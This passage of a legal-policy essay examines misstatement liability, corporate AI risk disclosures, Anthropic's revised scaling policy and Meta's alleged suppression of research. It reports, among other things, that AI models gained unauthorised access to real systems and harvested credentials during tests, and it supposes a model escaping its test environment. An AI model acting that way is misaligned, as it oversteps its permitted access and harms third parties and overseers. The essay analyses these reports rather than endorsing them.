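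This summary comes from Facebook's petition, and Facebook had an interest in making the Ninth Circuit look extreme. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling against Facebook in place (Mann, *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*).

The difference could matter a lot for AI. Suppose a model escapes its test environment in March but does no damage, and the company fixes the gap cheaply. In October, the company warns investors that its models "may" escape. The warning is probably acceptable under the middle rule, because the company expects no harm to its business, but it could be misleading under the Ninth Circuit's rule as Facebook describes it.

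Anthropic reduced this risk in its October 2026 prospectus by describing some events that had already happened. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight, a claim that an insider with the test transcripts could check.

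Other warnings in the prospectus remain conditional. Anthropic uses its models for much of its own research, including safety research, and warned that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work", as Nolan reported. The four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, so investors cannot tell from their disclosure whether a model has already undermined Anthropic's research. An insider who knew of such a case would have a much stronger claim than one who thought the general tone was too optimistic.

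The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Facebook's prospectus, but length is a poor measure of candour. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the company tells the public little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus covering them. Mowshowitz instead criticises Anthropic for playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If staff had firm plans to hold back profitable models on safety grounds, the filing might have misled investors who cared only about returns.

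SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into sexualised images made with its AI, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). It was less specific about xAI's staff. SOC Investment Group complained that the filing left out a post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Investors could find Musk's public post for themselves, so its omission is a weak basis for a misstatement claim. OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)), so outsiders have no equivalent prospectus to examine.

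Companies also disclose problems in test reports. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that in certain settings two of its models had knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts towards chemical weapons (Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026)). It judged the overall risk low but not negligible. After this disclosure, an insider could hardly allege that Anthropic had hidden the behaviour, but could still dispute its judgement that the risk was low.

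### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which does not include that pledge.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had been slow to act. One company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which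 found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for loosening its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research.

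Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, says that such a declaration could have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a pause. This does not show that Anthropic ever misreported a result, but it is a good reason to compare its past statements about thresholds with its test records.

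Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic's best answer is that the pledge always contained an exception. A footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund accept this, but say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

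An insider could base a misstatement claim on that gap if a record showed that Anthropic's leaders had already decided not to pause while they were still citing the pledge in public. Without such a record, the evidence shows only that the company changed its mind and announced it. Williams and Freund thought a pause had been unlikely anyway, and on balance they preferred an honest, weaker policy to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep.

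Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept its existing safeguards, so an outsider who checked only the safeguards would have noticed no change. For example, protection against theft by state-level hackers went from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. Readers can find such changes by comparing versions of the policy, which Anthropic lists by date. The list includes marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0, which made by far the biggest change.

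A reworded threshold is easier to miss than a deleted pledge. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold, though they might have met the old one. Because "below the threshold" can mean different things in old and new reports, comparing them requires checking both definitions.

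### Google's principles and the statement against Anthropic

Google withdrew its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In a blog post that month, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google replaced its list of uses it would not pursue with a commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch objected that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

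The new wording is much harder to contradict. Under the old principles, an insider could ask whether a system was a weapon, but now they would have to argue about whether oversight was appropriate or a use was lawful. Still, a company can't withdraw a promise retroactively, so the change doesn't resolve the former employee's SEC complaint about help Google gave in July 2024.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cited its dropped pledge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark were among the signatories, and the statement had more than 1,000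 signatures within a week, according to the organisers' newsletter *AISN #86*.

The statement shows how many people distrust the company, but it would be a weak misstatement claim because "safe" is too vague to test and Anthropic had itself published both the warnings and the change of policy.

### What former Meta researchers said about suppressed research

Sattizahn and Savage testified in September 2025 as part of a disclosure by six current and former Meta researchers. They alleged that Meta had responded to Haugen's leak by controlling what its researchers could learn. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes lawyers who reviewed plans, data and reports at every stage, softened findings and had evidence destroyed. Meta also allegedly had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them.

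According to Sattizahn, 44% of VR users in one of his early surveys reported harm within three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He said that Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from later research because it considered the answers too risky to have. Meta also allegedly demanded that he erase evidence from interviews in Germany that adults were asking underage users for sex acts and nude photos. Savage wanted to measure how many children suffered such harms in VR but said Meta would not allow it.

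Meta said the allegations were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" (quoted in Savage, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). It denied any blanket ban on research about children under 13 and said privacy law required it to delete information collected from them without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved almost 180 VR studies on safety and well-being since 2022 and that its lawyers never edited results.

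Sattizahn answered that the privacy rules did not apply because the team had interviewed a consenting mother, not her child. The six researchers had never alleged a blanket ban, and they had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The two sides still directly contradict each other about editing. Sattizahn says lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures. Drafts and final versions, with the lawyers' comments, would show who is right.

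No published count shows that Meta did less research after Haugen came forward. The testimony contains no totals for the years before and after 2021, and Meta gave no earlier figure to compare with its figure of 180. A count of studies on children's safety in VR might even show an increase, because Savage says Meta had no researcher dedicated to the subject until Savage took on that role in 2022. The number of studies is a poor test of this allegation, because a company could run more studies while removing the questions most likely to reveal harm. Better measures would be the share of proposed safety studies that Meta refused and the number of findings that changed between the first draft and the final report, but Meta has published neither.

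A company's claim not to know something can be literally true because it chose not to find out. According to Savage, Meta deliberately avoided collecting data on the large number of underage children using its headsets, then said in 2023 that it had no record of them. An insider would have no usage report to contradict that statement, but an email telling researchers not to look would be evidence of deliberate recklessness, which can satisfy the scienter requirement in securities law.

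### Lawyers' advice as a shield

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential requests for legal advice, and the answers, from a court. It usually does not apply if the client wanted the advice to commit a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to amend research on teenagers' mental health to reduce legal liability. The judge did not decide whether staff had followed the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

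The judge ordered Meta to hand over four documents from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta called the discussions routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). That denial does not cover findings staff reworded or questions they never asked.

Judges in the federal litigation in California were less willing to set the privilege aside. In January 2026, one decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June, a magistrate judge also rejected the states' attempt to use the exception, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social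 media MDL* (2026). These versions may be more useful than the lawyers' emails because a reader can compare the slides directly.

Meta also claimed privilege over documents that it later released. School districts and attorneys general planned to seek sanctions over more than 73,841 of them, which arrived months after the deadline for gathering evidence (Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*). The delay shows how long an overbroad privilege claim can keep records from the other side. The number of documents does not prove that Meta planned to hide research, because a large lawsuit will produce some honest mistakes.

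On 21 August 2026, during the states' trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block all of Sattizahn's testimony about Meta's lawyers. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she said that a lawyer commenting on ongoing research was giving business advice, which attorney-client privilege does not protect. If a lawyer privately told a researcher to change a report, and the company then issued the revised version, the instruction might be privileged, but the researcher could still describe what was in the original.

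The judge also protected one exhibit as pure legal opinion and doubted that VR research was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. Meta settled within days, so the jury never decided whether its lawyers had distorted research. When Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement, she again raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

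### Duties to test, and outside auditors

A legal duty to test and publish makes it harder for a company to stop looking for problems. California's SB 53 imposes such a duty on large AI developers, but a company that designs its own tests can still avoid awkward questions. A stronger duty would specify some of the questions and how often companies must ask them, so that results can be compared from year to year. It could also require companies to keep drafts and to record every safety study that a manager or lawyer refused, and why. Under such a rule, there would be a record of Savage's proposal to measure harm to children, even though the study never took place.

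Outside auditors could check these records without making them public. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic hires a third party each year to review whether it has followed its main procedures. But it requires independent review of its risk reports only when a model is exceptionally capable and the company has removed a significant part of the report. Otherwise, Williams and Freund write, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web.

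On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see, because an auditor who reads only finished reports would miss a deleted question or a rejected study. The auditors will also need some protection from dismissal, since the companies they criticise will be paying them.

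### Whether the law punishes the companies that study most

Misstatement claims can do the most harm to companies that investigate their own products. Facebook had damaging surveys because it employed researchers to run them. A rival that never asked teenagers about body image would have had no such surveys to leak. If Sattizahn and Savage are right, Meta concluded that studying its products made it more vulnerable to these claims.

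The usual reply is that the liability comes from the contradiction and not from the research. A company can run as many studies as it likes if it corrects its public statements when the results are bad. Suppose a study has a 30% chance of finding a serious problem, the record has a 20% chance of reaching a court, and the penalty for a contradictory assurance is $1 billion:

- If the company would keep making the assurance whatever the study found, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $60 million.
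- If it would withdraw the assurance after a bad result, the expected penalty for a misstatement is zero.

This is a good answer for an honest company, but it also shows why a dishonest one would prefer not to run the study. A $1 million fine for skipping a required test would do little to change that choice. The fine would have to be comparable to the penalty a company faces if it is caught contradicting what it knew.

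The reply is also weaker for harm claims. A company that corrects its statements can still lose a lawsuit from an injured user who uses its research as evidence, and it may lose customers by withdrawing an assurance. Lawmakers could restrict the use of voluntary safety research as proof that a product caused an injury, while still allowing anyone to use it to show that a public statement was false. Companies would then have less reason to avoid research, without gaining any freedom to misdescribe it. But the restriction would make it harder for injured people to prove their claims, because they often have no better evidence than the company's own studies, so lawmakers would need a strong reason to adopt it.

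Victims would lose nothing if a law protected the researchers themselves. Sattizahn said Meta's lawyers warned researchers of "negative outcomes" if they did not follow legal advice, and Savage feared that testifying would put former colleagues at risk. The law could forbid retaliation against staff who record an unwelcome finding or object when someone changes it, even if they never contact a regulator.
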